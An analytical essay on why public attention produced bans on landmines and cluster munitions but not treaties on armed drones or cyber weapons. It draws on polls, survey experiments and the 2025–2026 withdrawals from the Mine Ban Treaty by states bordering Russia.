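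Press and parliamentary pressure made this inconsistency politically damaging. British officials knew the risk from the 1997 landmine negotiations, when they had complained that fear of the newspapers limited how they could negotiate. Ministers had to keep defending the M-85 publicly in parliamentary questions and debates. On May 28, 2008, two days before the Dublin conference agreed on the treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions.

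Military advice seems to have followed the change more than it caused it. The Ministry of Defence had wanted to keep the M-85. Retired British commanders called for a ban in a letter to *The Times* as the Dublin conference opened, which gave Brown some protection against the charge of weakening the army. But they were no longer responsible for military planning, and their letter came after the government had already conceded much of the argument.

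Concern for reputation probably explains the direction of British policy, and pressure from the press and Parliament probably explains its timing. Cabinet papers could show whether ministers saw it this way. It is much less clear that ordinary voters cared. A leaked letter, parliamentary debates and a letter from generals are mostly signs of attention among people who already follow politics closely. A prime minister may act on what these people say without expecting to lose votes by ignoring them.

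### What else had changed

A third period, between the failure of the 1970s and the ban, helps to separate the effect of attention from the effects of the other changes. After the Kosovo war, governments had the landmine treaty as a model, campaigners had experience and researchers had better data, but there was still no ban.

| | 1974–1980 | 1999–2003 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Low | Brief, after Kosovo | High by the end |
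| Landmine treaty as a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organized campaign | Part of the protests against the Vietnam War | Landmine groups with other priorities | A dedicated coalition |
| Evidence on unexploded bomblets | Scattered reports | Systematic data from Kosovo | More data, including on newer designs |
| Champion state | Sweden led the proposal, until 1976 | None | Norway |
| Forum | Red Cross and UN conferences | CCW | Separate conferences |
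| Result | No restriction | Duties to clean up | Ban for members |

The landmine treaty, experienced campaigners and data from the field were therefore not enough for a ban, although they may have been necessary. Between 2003 and 2008, public attention grew, a dedicated coalition formed, Norway took the lead and the negotiations moved out of the CCW. These changes came so close together that nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Rosert's counts also end in 1980, so the judgment that attention was high by 2008 rests mainly on participants' accounts.

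Some governments had started to act before the war in Lebanon. Belgium's ban came months earlier, and Borrie traces the development of Norwegian policy back to 2001. Norway had also been one of the seven sponsors of the failed proposal in 1974, but at that time it had no successful example of a treaty made without the great powers. The war in Lebanon gave Norway a reason to act, and it could justify negotiating outside the CCW after the CCW's failure that November.

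The end of the Cold War had also removed the massed Soviet tank armies that many cluster munitions were meant to stop. This probably made the ban easier for European governments to accept, but not all the weapons they gave up were obsolete. France, for example, withdrew an artillery shell whose 63 bomblets had self-destruct devices. The United States, Russia, China and Israel kept their cluster munitions and stayed outside the treaty.

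## Why concern about armed drones and cyber weapons has not led to a treaty

Armed drones and cyber weapons have worried many people for more than a decade, but neither has had the broad coalition and the champion state that produced the ban on cluster munitions. In the 2010s most people in most countries objected to American drone strikes, but hardly anyone demanded a treaty. With cyber weapons, people mainly fear being attacked, and they want protection more than limits on the weapons. The attributes Watts identifies also suggest that both weapons are hard to restrict.

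### Opinion on drone strikes

The most comparable figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. In 2012, 2013 and 2014 it asked people whether they approved of the United States using drones to strike extremists in places such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In the first survey more than half disapproved in 17 of 20 countries, according to Drake (2013), in *U.S. Use of Drones, Under New Scrutiny, Has Been Widely Opposed Abroad*. A year later half or more disapproved in 31 of 39 countries, as reported in Dawn's *Drone strikes unpopular across globe, says US survey*. In 2014 opponents outnumbered supporters in 39 of 44 countries, according to Pew Research Center's *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2014) gave these results for individual countries:

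| Country, 2014 | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 65% | 27% |
| Kenya | 53% | 38% |
| United States | 52% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 42% | 39% |
| China | 35% | 52% |
| Tunisia | 17% | 77% |
| Russia | 7% | 78% |
| Malaysia | 6% | 80% |

American approval of drone strikes had been higher in 2012, at 62 percent. Both 74 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats approved, so neither party had much to gain from opposing the strikes.

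These numbers measure opinion of American policy as much as opinion of the weapon. Someone who objects to the United States killing people in Yemen may not object to their own army owning the same aircraft. In 2012, 81 percent of Turks disapproved of the American strikes, but Turkey later became one of the world's main exporters of armed drones. Russia, where disapproval was almost as high in 2014, has since used drones against Ukraine on a very large scale.

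The opposition to drone strikes also had few consequences. In Pew Research Center's 2014 survey, a median of 65 percent across 43 countries had a favorable view of the United States, almost the same as the year before. Surveillance did more damage, at least to confidence in President Obama, which fell most in Germany and Brazil, where American agencies had listened to national leaders' private telephone calls. In Germany it fell from 88 to 71 percent. Drone strikes were unpopular in many more countries, but they happened far away, to people most respondents would never meet.

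There is less direct evidence of how much attention the public pays to drones, but most of it suggests little. Ceccoli and Bing (2015), in *Explaining Divergent Attitudes Toward Lethal Drone Strikes*, describe the drone program as a low-salience issue even in the United States. In India, nearly half of Pew's respondents in 2012 had no opinion. A study of 837 articles from the Italian newspaper *La Stampa* between 2001 and 2016 found the word "drones" in only 44, although American drones were flying from a base in Sicily by the end of that period. Coverage also depended on which country used the drones. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) reports that French strikes in Africa received 60 percent less coverage than American ones, although both countries used the same type of drone against the same threat. The public also seemed to consider the French strikes more legitimate.

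In a November 2025 survey of 2,052 British adults, 79 percent agreed that the country should equip its troops with the latest drone technology and 4 percent disagreed, according to the UK Defence Journal. Even among Green Party supporters, 64 percent agreed. In Pew's 2012 survey the British were almost evenly divided on American drone strikes, with 44 percent approving and 47 percent disapproving. The two surveys can't be used to measure a change in British opinion, because the questions were different. The 2025 question was about British troops, and few people will say that their own troops should go without a weapon the enemy has. It also came with a claim that drones cause more than 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine.

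### What happens when people hear the arguments

Question wording had already made a large difference to American results. Zenko noted in *World and Women Hates U.S. Drone Strikes* that 83 percent of Americans supported the strikes in a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 21 points more than in Pew's survey that year. The political scientist Sarah Kreps suspected that the questions in such polls presupposed the government's case. One poll asked about using drones "to kill high-level terrorism suspects overseas," wording that leaves out any doubt about who the targets are and who else might die.

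Kreps tested this with a survey experiment, published in 2014, which she summarized for the website Good Authority. Some respondents read that the targets of drone strikes might not be combatants or that the strikes harmed civilians. Others read that American or international law might not authorize the strikes, and a control group read neither. About 52 percent of the control group supported the strikes. Information about harm to non-combatants reduced support to between 27 and 29 percent, but doubts about legal authorization had no statistically significant effect.

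Legal arguments did better in a second experiment, described in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (Kreps and Wallace, 2016). Kreps and Wallace surveyed about 2,000 American adults in September 2013, varying both the argument about drone strikes and the speaker. In some versions the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, defended the strikes. In others the United Nations or a human rights organization criticized them as ineffective or as violations of international law. *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, the researchers' article for OpenGlobalRights, reports that the legal criticisms lowered approval by 6 to 8 points. Criticism of effectiveness had about half that effect, and the government's arguments changed little.

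The two experiments tested different legal claims, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the first, the legal doubts were about whether anyone had authorized the strikes. In the second, a well-known organization said that the strikes violated another country's sovereignty or failed to protect civilians. Concern for civilians probably explains part of the second result, but not all of it, since the argument about sovereignty also worked. A reply in OpenGlobalRights' *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care* objected that Kreps and Wallace had left out what may be the strongest argument for drones, which is that they spare the attacker's own soldiers.

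*Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) tested that argument on 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022. Everyone read an invented news story about al-Qaeda camps in Yemen, from which terrorists had tried to bomb an airliner from the respondent's country. In the story, the government planned to respond with either paratroopers or drones. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones. Telling people explicitly that drones put no soldiers at risk raised support for drones only to 4.06, although respondents did then expect fewer casualties. A sentence about civilian deaths in earlier strikes had a larger effect, lowering support. The article reports a drop of more than one point, but its effect size of 0.27 standard deviations works out at about 0.6 points.

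The preference for drones also depends on the alternative. A Just Security review of earlier studies concluded that drones may increase public opposition compared with manned operations. Alparone and colleagues, however, compared drones with a ground assault, which most people probably see as a bigger step than an air strike.

A campaign against drones could therefore have changed some minds, because much of the American support was weak and a single sentence about civilians could halve it. But respondents in these experiments heard the criticism once, with no rebuttal, and gave their opinion minutes later. They were also judging whether to carry out a strike, not whether states should ban or limit drones, so a respondent who turned against the strike might still have wanted the air force to keep them.

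### Critics who asked for something else

Armed drones did draw organized opposition. Protesters from the American peace group Code Pink repeatedly interrupted the February 2013 Senate hearing on John Brennan, an architect of the drone program whom Obama had nominated to lead the CIA. That October, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International published investigations of strikes in Yemen and Pakistan. The two groups asked the United States to disclose the facts, obey existing law and compensate victims, but they did not ask for a ban on the aircraft. Peter Maurer, the president of the ICRC, had said earlier that year that armed drones are subject to the same laws of war as weapons launched from manned aircraft.

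Both gatekeepers had thus decided that the problem with drones was how governments used them. In February 2014 the European Parliament took a similar view, voting 534 to 49 to condemn targeted killings outside the law and to ask that arms control regimes include armed drones. It called for a ban only on weapons that choose their own targets, which a separate campaign already opposed. In 2021 a small network called Ban Killer Drones began asking for a treaty against all armed drones, but many governments had already bought them.

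Critics of drone use got some of what they asked for. In May 2013 President Obama announced that strikes outside active war zones would require near-certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. Press coverage, lawsuits and pressure from Congress all came before the decision, so public attention deserves some credit. But Obama had made the rule alone, and in 2017 his successor replaced it with a looser one.

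In Germany, opponents delayed the arming of military drones. Soldiers told legislators that with unarmed drones they could only watch attacks on their camps, but the Social Democratic leader Norbert Walter-Borjans argued that the line between defending soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin. In December 2020, his party withheld its support for arming the drones. Legislators approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

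### Export rules and the spread of drones

The closest thing to an international agreement on armed drones is a declaration that the United States issued with more than forty other governments in October 2016. They agreed that existing international law applies to armed drones, that states should export them responsibly and consider the buyer's human rights record, and that exporters should be open about their sales. More than fifty governments eventually joined, but China and Israel, both leading exporters, did not. The declaration imposed no legal duties, and plans for more detailed standards have not led to a binding agreement.

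An older arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, had more effect on the market. Its 35 member states voluntarily limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it also covers uncrewed aircraft. According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu 2025), members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometers. This group includes large armed drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper. The regime's founders were thinking of nuclear delivery, and it has never had rules on how drones that carry ordinary missiles may be used.

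The United States has loosened its reading of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) several times, including in 2020. On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would judge drone exports as it does sales of manned fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. An official said the policy would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China." *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, went further and argued that the targeted spread of American missiles and drones was "part of the solution."

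Controls on smaller and dual-use drones have changed too. In August 2026 the US Commerce Department raised the flight time at which national security restrictions apply from 30 minutes to three hours, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). It tightened controls for some countries, especially those under sanctions or embargoes. China announced a revision on October 19. Since November 18, exporters have needed a license for specified drones, engines, autopilots and related technologies, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) reported that the revision tightened controls on some riskier products and eased them for others that civilians now use widely.

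Ukraine's government was wary of letting its manufacturers sell abroad because it had struggled for years to equip about a million soldiers, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs*.

Voters seem to have had little part in these decisions. Brookings' *Americans support exporting drones to Ukraine* describes an American experiment in which researchers varied the buyer, the purpose of the drones and the export policy, among other details. The export policy made no difference to support. The buyer mattered most, with 62 percent in favor of exports to Ukraine and 46 percent to Saudi Arabia. Support was also somewhat lower for drones meant for strikes (53 percent) than for humanitarian assistance (59 percent). An official who relaxes the missile rules therefore risks little public opposition unless the buyer is unpopular.

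### Whether indifference explains the missing drone treaty

The obvious alternative explanation is that these weapons are militarily useful. The United States, Israel and Britain were the first countries to have armed drones. According to figures that Alparone and colleagues cite, fifteen more had acquired them by 2016, and more than half of those had used them in strikes. Ukraine used Turkish drones early in the war against Russia and later adapted civilian models in large numbers. For a government watching this war, a ban on armed drones would mean giving up one of the cheapest ways to stop an invading army.

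The usefulness of armed drones explains the lack of a treaty since 2022 well, but it explains the early 2010s less well, when very few countries had them and public opposition was at its widest. Governments without drones could have written a treaty among themselves, as many states without large stocks of mines did in 1997, and their voters would probably have approved. No government offered to host a conference to negotiate one. Some may already have been planning to buy drones. But low public salience must also have contributed, because a foreign minister who ignored the subject faced no political consequences at home, and no coalition was asking for a meeting.

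Drones' resemblance to ordinary aircraft also discouraged a coalition from forming. Surgeons had documented the distinctive injuries caused by landmines, but a missile causes the same wounds whether a drone or a jet fires it. Most objections to drone strikes, such as civilian deaths and killing outside war zones, apply equally to cruise missiles and commando raids. A ban on drones would have left these practices legal. Critics who believed this had good reason to ask for better targeting rules instead, which suggests that the lack of a treaty campaign was partly deliberate.

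More attention in the early 2010s would most likely have led to further limits on the American program, but a treaty would have needed a clear legal objection to the weapon itself. The organizations best placed to raise such an objection did not believe there was one.

### Fear of cyberattacks without a campaign

No mass campaign seeks to ban cyber weapons, even though people worry much more about cyberattacks than about drone strikes in distant countries. In a 2022 Pew survey of 19 countries, a median of about two-thirds of respondents called cyberattacks from other countries a major threat to their own. Of the five threats in the survey, only climate change and false information online worried more people.

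Part of the explanation is that polls showing concern about these weapons measure fear of somebody else's weapons. In an experiment by Allison and colleagues on American strikes against an enemy factory, respondents rated cyber weapons at least as acceptable as conventional ones. So a person can fear a foreign cyberattack and still prefer that their own government use cyber weapons rather than bombs.

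In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they thought the damage was comparable. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Shandler and colleagues showed invented news reports of attacks to people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Deadly cyberattacks produced much stronger demands for retaliation than those that killed nobody. Real cyberattacks have rarely caused deaths that the public could see, so they have seldom provoked the anger that might support a campaign for a treaty.

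Even when people are angry, they more naturally demand retaliation and better defenses than a treaty. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans in 2018 and 2020 about four uses of autonomous technology. People who knew more about AI were more favorable to its use in cars, surgery and cyber defense, but not in weapons. The public apparently sees cyber defense as closer to a useful civilian service than to a weapon, although the same experts may work on both defense and attack.

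The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was as good an occasion as any to campaign for a treaty on cyber weapons. It spread around the world through a software flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept for its own use. It disrupted at least 81 health service trusts in England, and hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. The weapon had an identifiable origin, its victims included sick people, and journalists around the world covered it. But the debate in Britain was mostly about outdated computers and who should have updated them. Nobody is known to have died from the attack, and the postponed operations left patients with no injuries that could be photographed.

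### Norms, a company's proposal and a permanent forum

Diplomats have discussed cyber weapons since 1998, when Russia raised the subject at the United Nations. Their most important result came in 2015, when experts from twenty states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks. On December 23 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack.

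The norms on cyber operations, like Protocol IV on blinding lasers, emerged from expert work with very little public attention. Unlike the protocol, which imposed a legal duty on the states that accepted it, the norms were voluntary, so governments that intended to continue cyber operations could easily accept them.

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention. Governments would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure or technology companies in peacetime, to report software flaws to manufacturers instead of hoarding them, and to show restraint in developing cyber weapons. An independent organization would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible. The WannaCry attack three months later seemed to prove Smith's point about hoarded flaws, but no government championed the proposal.

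In 2018, Microsoft tried to mobilize the public with an online petition, Digital Peace Now. The company knew the technology as well as any government did, but it was an unusual sponsor for a humanitarian campaign because it sold the software under attack and would have benefited if states took responsibility for security. Landmine campaigners, by contrast, had come from organizations that treated the wounded. Microsoft's effort led mainly to voluntary pledges, including one by 34 technology companies in April 2018 not to help governments attack innocent civilians.

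The UN talks have continued since a group of experts failed to agree in 2017, and later negotiations were open to all member states. In July 2025 these states agreed to create the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum where diplomats can regularly discuss threats, existing law and possible new rules. It was due to start work in 2026 and, like the CCW, decides by consensus.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Its members must criminalize offenses such as illegal access and online fraud, and help one another collect electronic evidence. People sometimes mistake the convention for an arms control treaty, but it does not stop militaries from developing, stockpiling or using cyber weapons.

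### Why a cyber treaty is difficult with or without public pressure

Cyber attacks are usually secret, so campaigners lack the sort of evidence they used against mines and cluster munitions. The CIA's drone strikes were secret too, but they left wreckage and witnesses, and journalists could count them. A government that breaks into a foreign network usually says nothing about it, and the victim often keeps quiet too. Campaigners find it hard to shame a government for attacks that its citizens have never heard of. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted making Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010.

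Project Ploughshares calls such technologies "omni-use." For example, a security company may write the same code to test a client's defenses that an army writes to break into a power station. Inspection could also make a cyber weapon useless. These weapons often work only because the target does not know about a flaw in its software, and showing one to inspectors could lead somebody to repair the flaw. Even an honest government would therefore have a strong reason to refuse inspection.

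Identifying an attacker is still difficult, but that difficulty explains the lack of a treaty less well than it did in 2015. In February 2018, for example, the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. States have also agreed to bans without inspections, including those on gas and blinding lasers.

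States could also prohibit attacks on particular targets, such as hospitals, which would avoid the need to define the weapon. Project Ploughshares observes that cyberattacks usually harm civilians indirectly, by damaging the infrastructure they rely on, and that attacks on hospitals have encouraged a more "human-centric" approach to the subject. Public pressure might matter most for this kind of treaty, because the rule is easy to explain and few governments would want to defend such attacks.

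Disagreement among governments has been a larger obstacle to a broader treaty than public indifference. Russia has repeatedly proposed binding rules on information security. Western governments have replied that existing international law already applies to cyber operations, and have feared that Russia's version would help authoritarian states justify censorship. A humanitarian campaign has no obvious side to join in this dispute. Russia, the main advocate of a treaty, was also conducting cyberattacks on its neighbor.

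### Fear as a reason to want the weapon

Fear of a weapon can create support for acquiring it as well as for limiting it. In a 2018 American survey cited by Horowitz and colleagues, 30 percent of respondents supported developing AI for warfare, but 45 percent did when asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people who see more risk in AI also support its military use more.

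Whether people want arms limits or more weapons probably depends on what they think the danger is. Landmines killed farmers and children long after a war, and more mines would not have protected them. But a government can promise to protect people from a hostile army's drones or hackers by building up its own forces, while a treaty protects them only if the enemy joins and obeys it.

Poland provides the most suggestive evidence that a nearby threat raises demand for drones. It ordered 24 Turkish drones in 2021, and its defense minister at the time said that no modern army could do without them. In the experiment by Alparone and colleagues in May 2022, three months after the invasion of neighboring Ukraine, Poles clearly preferred drones to paratroopers, while Germans showed no significant preference. This comparison does not prove that the nearby threat raised demand, because the question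 was about terrorists in Yemen and the two countries also differ in their history and attitudes to military force.

Other evidence goes against a simple link between fear and demand. In September 2025, less than a week after 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, pollsters asked Europeans about defense budgets. Euromaidan Press' *Europe's sleepwalk into danger* reports that 67 percent favored an increase, seven points fewer than in April. That is still a large majority, and the question was about defense spending in general, which competes with pensions and hospitals. The British poll two months later asked about drones without mentioning their cost, and hardly anyone objected.

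## Whether bans won by campaigning last when governments feel threatened

Fear of invasion can also lead governments to abandon bans they have already accepted. No state left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first 26 years. Then Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, left within two months of one another. Ukraine announced that it would stop applying the treaty while it was at war. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

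### How the states left

A member can withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty by notifying the other members, the United Nations and the Security Council and explaining its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. A country that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends, which prevents a government from dropping the ban when it most wants mines.

The defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty in March 2025, and Finland's government announced the same plan two weeks later. According to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025), all five cited growing military threats from Russia. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine, so these governments expected to face a weapon they had agreed not to use. Their parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities.

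| State | Vote in 2025 | For | Against | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | April 16 | 66 | 14 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 8 | 107 | 0 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | June 4 | 81 | 1 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | June 19 | 157 | 18 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | June 25 | 413 | 15 | February 20, 2026 |

SIPRI reverses the last two dates. But Demokraatti's Finnish report *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) also puts Finland's exit in January, and Global Rift's newsletter *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) puts Poland's on February 20.

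Ukraine had more use for mines than any of the five. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on June 29, 2025, but withdrawal could not lawfully take effect until the war ended, so on July 21 the government announced that it was suspending the treaty until then. Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as arguing that Russia's mass use of mines had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor."

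The Mine Ban Treaty has no provision for suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) calls Ukraine's suspension unlawful, because the prohibitions also apply during armed conflict, and reports that several states sent objections to the UN. The objections had no visible effect. In Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), the campaign's researchers described growing signs that Ukraine was using mines, though the scale was unclear. A year later they listed Ukraine among the countries that had used them.

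Lithuania's exit from the Convention on Cluster Munitions followed the same procedure. Its parliament approved the withdrawal in July 2024 by 103 votes to 1, the government gave notice that September, and the exit took effect on March 6, 2025. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, so it left to keep them as an option. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland could not withdraw because they had never joined. The number of withdrawals therefore makes support for the treaty among Russia's neighbors look stronger than it is. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that new threats of cluster munition procurement and proliferation arose in 2026.

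### What voters thought of leaving

The votes may have been lopsided because voters wanted the mines, or because so few voters cared that no large party saw a reason to object. The evidence on public opinion is indirect, but it suggests some of both.

Organized opposition was small. Human Rights Watch reports that at least 80,000 people from across Europe signed a petition against the withdrawals. Even if all of them lived in the five countries, that would be about one signature for every 600 inhabitants.

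Fear of war was widespread. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, cites a February 2026 Eurobarometer survey in which 68 percent of Europeans believed their country was under threat and 74 percent thought defense spending should stay the same or rise. The guide concludes that fear makes people receptive to their governments' security arguments and less interested in protecting civilians. This is plausible, but neither question mentioned mines, and someone who wants a larger defense budget may not want it spent on them.

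Most people in the five countries probably accepted the decision as one part of rearmament, without thinking much about the weapon. Campaigners in the 1990s had led people to associate mines with the farmers and children they harmed, but in 2025 Poles and Estonians had reason to think of the Russian infantry that mines might stop. The treaty's defenders would have had to draw attention back to the victims while the war in Ukraine filled the news.

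### American transfers to Ukraine

The United States belongs to neither treaty, but for years it mostly followed some of their rules. The war in Ukraine changed that in two steps.

In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets, because ordinary shells were running short. The Pentagon promised to choose types with a failure rate of no more than 2.35 percent, although independent checks in earlier wars had regularly found more failures than armies claimed. Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into cities and to record where it used them. Neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so the transfer broke no treaty obligation of either country. Britain, Canada and Spain, which had joined, said they disagreed but continued their own military aid.

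Opposition was larger in Congress than in European parliaments, but the reasons for it are unclear. That same month the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against an amendment to stop the transfer. Its Republican sponsor, Marjorie Taylor Greene, opposed all military aid to Ukraine, and 98 of the 147 votes for it came from Republicans. Many of them may have been voting against the aid more than against the weapon.

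American public opinion gave Biden some freedom to ship cluster munitions. In the January 2023 experiment by Allison and colleagues, respondents objected to cluster munitions far less than to chemical or nuclear weapons. They were judging strikes by American forces, and people may judge a shipment to a country under invasion more leniently.

In November 2024 Biden took a second step that was harder to reconcile with the law, approving the transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russia was now attacking with soldiers on foot ahead of its armored vehicles, and that Ukraine needed a way to slow them. The mines run on a battery and become inert within two weeks, but the Mine Ban Treaty makes no exception for such mines. Ukraine, unlike the United States, was a member and had promised never to acquire any anti-personnel mine.

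Mine survivors protested when the treaty's members met in Cambodia a few days later. Biden made the decision two weeks after the presidential election, too late for it to lose his party votes that year, so it is a poor test of how much the American public would have tolerated.

### Who uses mines now

Casualty figures have risen, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the withdrawals. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the campaign's yearbook, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, up from the 6,279 that UN News (2025) reported for 2024. At least 1,955 people died in 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearing charity MAG, reports that the 2025 total was the highest since 2020 and that 84 percent of the victims were civilians.

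Half of these casualties were in two countries that have never joined the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria. Syria's casualties rose by more than 50 percent, largely because people returned to contaminated areas after the Assad government fell. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) recorded 275 casualties in Ukraine.

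Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) states that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the 2025 casualty total. New use certainly did, especially in Myanmar, but the five withdrawals cannot have, because the first took effect four days before the end of the year. If they lead to more casualties, the increase will appear much later, and perhaps only if there is a war.

Five governments used anti-personnel mines in the period the yearbook covers: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine was a member of the treaty. Armed groups used them in at least twelve more countries, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, and the governments of those countries could not have prevented this just by obeying the treaty.

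The accusations between two other members, Thailand and Cambodia, may be more damaging. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of using mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. ABC News reports that researchers for the 2026 yearbook also found evidence of mine use in the area but could not identify who was responsible. Secret use by a member would give the others a reason to doubt everyone's promises, whereas a government that leaves openly at least accepts that the rules bind those who stay.

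Cluster munitions caused far fewer recorded casualties, 314 in 2024, including 193 in Ukraine. By then Russia and Ukraine had both used them for more than two years. Researchers for the Cluster Munition Coalition had found no use by any member of the treaty since states adopted it in 2008.

### Two readings of the withdrawals

One reading is that the bans depended on peace and required little sacrifice from their members. The timing supports this, because public attention to landmines had faded long before 2025, yet no country left the Mine Ban Treaty until Russia's invasion of Ukraine made a land war in Europe seem likely again. Five of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia have now left the treaty.

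These five states also joined late. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland did not finish joining until 2012. If late adopters mostly imitate other states, as Finnemore and Sikkink argue, few people in these countries had campaigned for the ban or were ready to defend it. Finland and Poland had clearly not come to take the norm for granted.

On the other reading, the treaty has withstood severe pressure and lost few members. Five states left, but MAG counts Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga as new members, so the total in December 2026 was 162, only two fewer than in September 2024. No state far from Russia has followed the five. American officials attached conditions to both transfers, and Ukraine claimed a legal basis for its suspension. Neither step would have been necessary if mines and cluster munitions had become ordinary weapons again.

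Some of the treaty's results are also expensive to reverse. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift, and 32 members have cleared all known minefields on their territory. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined and now wants to buy a million new ones for roughly €100 million. Demokraatti reports that about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them and that the army hopes production will start in 2028. In October 2026, the army was still asking which companies were interested. A government that had kept its old stocks could have laid mines on the day its withdrawal took effect.

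This delay will not last, though. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland together plan to produce millions of mines. Once European factories make mines again, other governments could buy them more easily, and the manufacturers will want new customers.

The membership figures overstate the case for the second reading, because most of the 162 members have no neighbor likely to invade them and lose almost nothing by staying. The Marshall Islands, for example, has no army. Members that face a serious threat are better evidence, and some of them have chosen to stay while others have chosen to leave.

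Norway borders Russia and has stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. It hosted the conference that completed the treaty and later led the effort against cluster munitions, so its governments have a reputation to protect. Its border is also short and lies in the far north, where the army may need mines less than the Finnish army does. Lebanon joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions even though Israel and Hezbollah had recently fought on its territory. Its people have lived for decades with mines and unexploded bomblets left by other armies.

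A threat from Russia led to withdrawal in five of the six cases, and low public attention made it easier for governments to act on that threat. Fading attention alone did not end any country's membership. The contrast between Lebanon and Poland suggests that the kind of danger matters too. People who know mines mainly for maiming their neighbors may want the ban even in a dangerous region, while people who expect an invasion may see mines as protection. Two countries are too few to prove this, and Poland also differs in having a much larger army that would know how to use mines.

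### How campaigners see their own position

The Harvard guide is based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, most of whom work on several weapons. They describe practical problems as well as political ones. Funding for humanitarian work fell by more than 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, so campaigns can do less research and bring fewer survivors to conferences. US visas and passes to important UN meetings have also become harder to get.

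The International Human Rights Clinic also reports that in recent years campaigns have focused on diplomats in Geneva and New York. It recommends paying more attention to officials in national capitals and to the general public, which can pressure them. "We also have to speak more to the general public," says Alma Taslidžan of the aid organization Humanity & Inclusion. National groups should lead this work, because politicians and voters are more likely to trust people who understand their country's situation. This advice fits what happened in the five countries, where defense ministries and parliaments made the decisions and diplomats in Geneva had little say.

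The guide also advises campaigners to talk about successes, such as destroyed stockpiles and cleared land, use simpler language and reach young people through social media. It suggests using surveys to influence governments and forming alliances with faith leaders, technology workers and even the military. It also recommends presenting setbacks as the work of particular states, not as a failure of the whole approach. That may be good for morale, but it is advice on persuasion and offers no evidence that the treaties are safe. The interviewees had all chosen to stay in the field, so their confidence in its future is not surprising.

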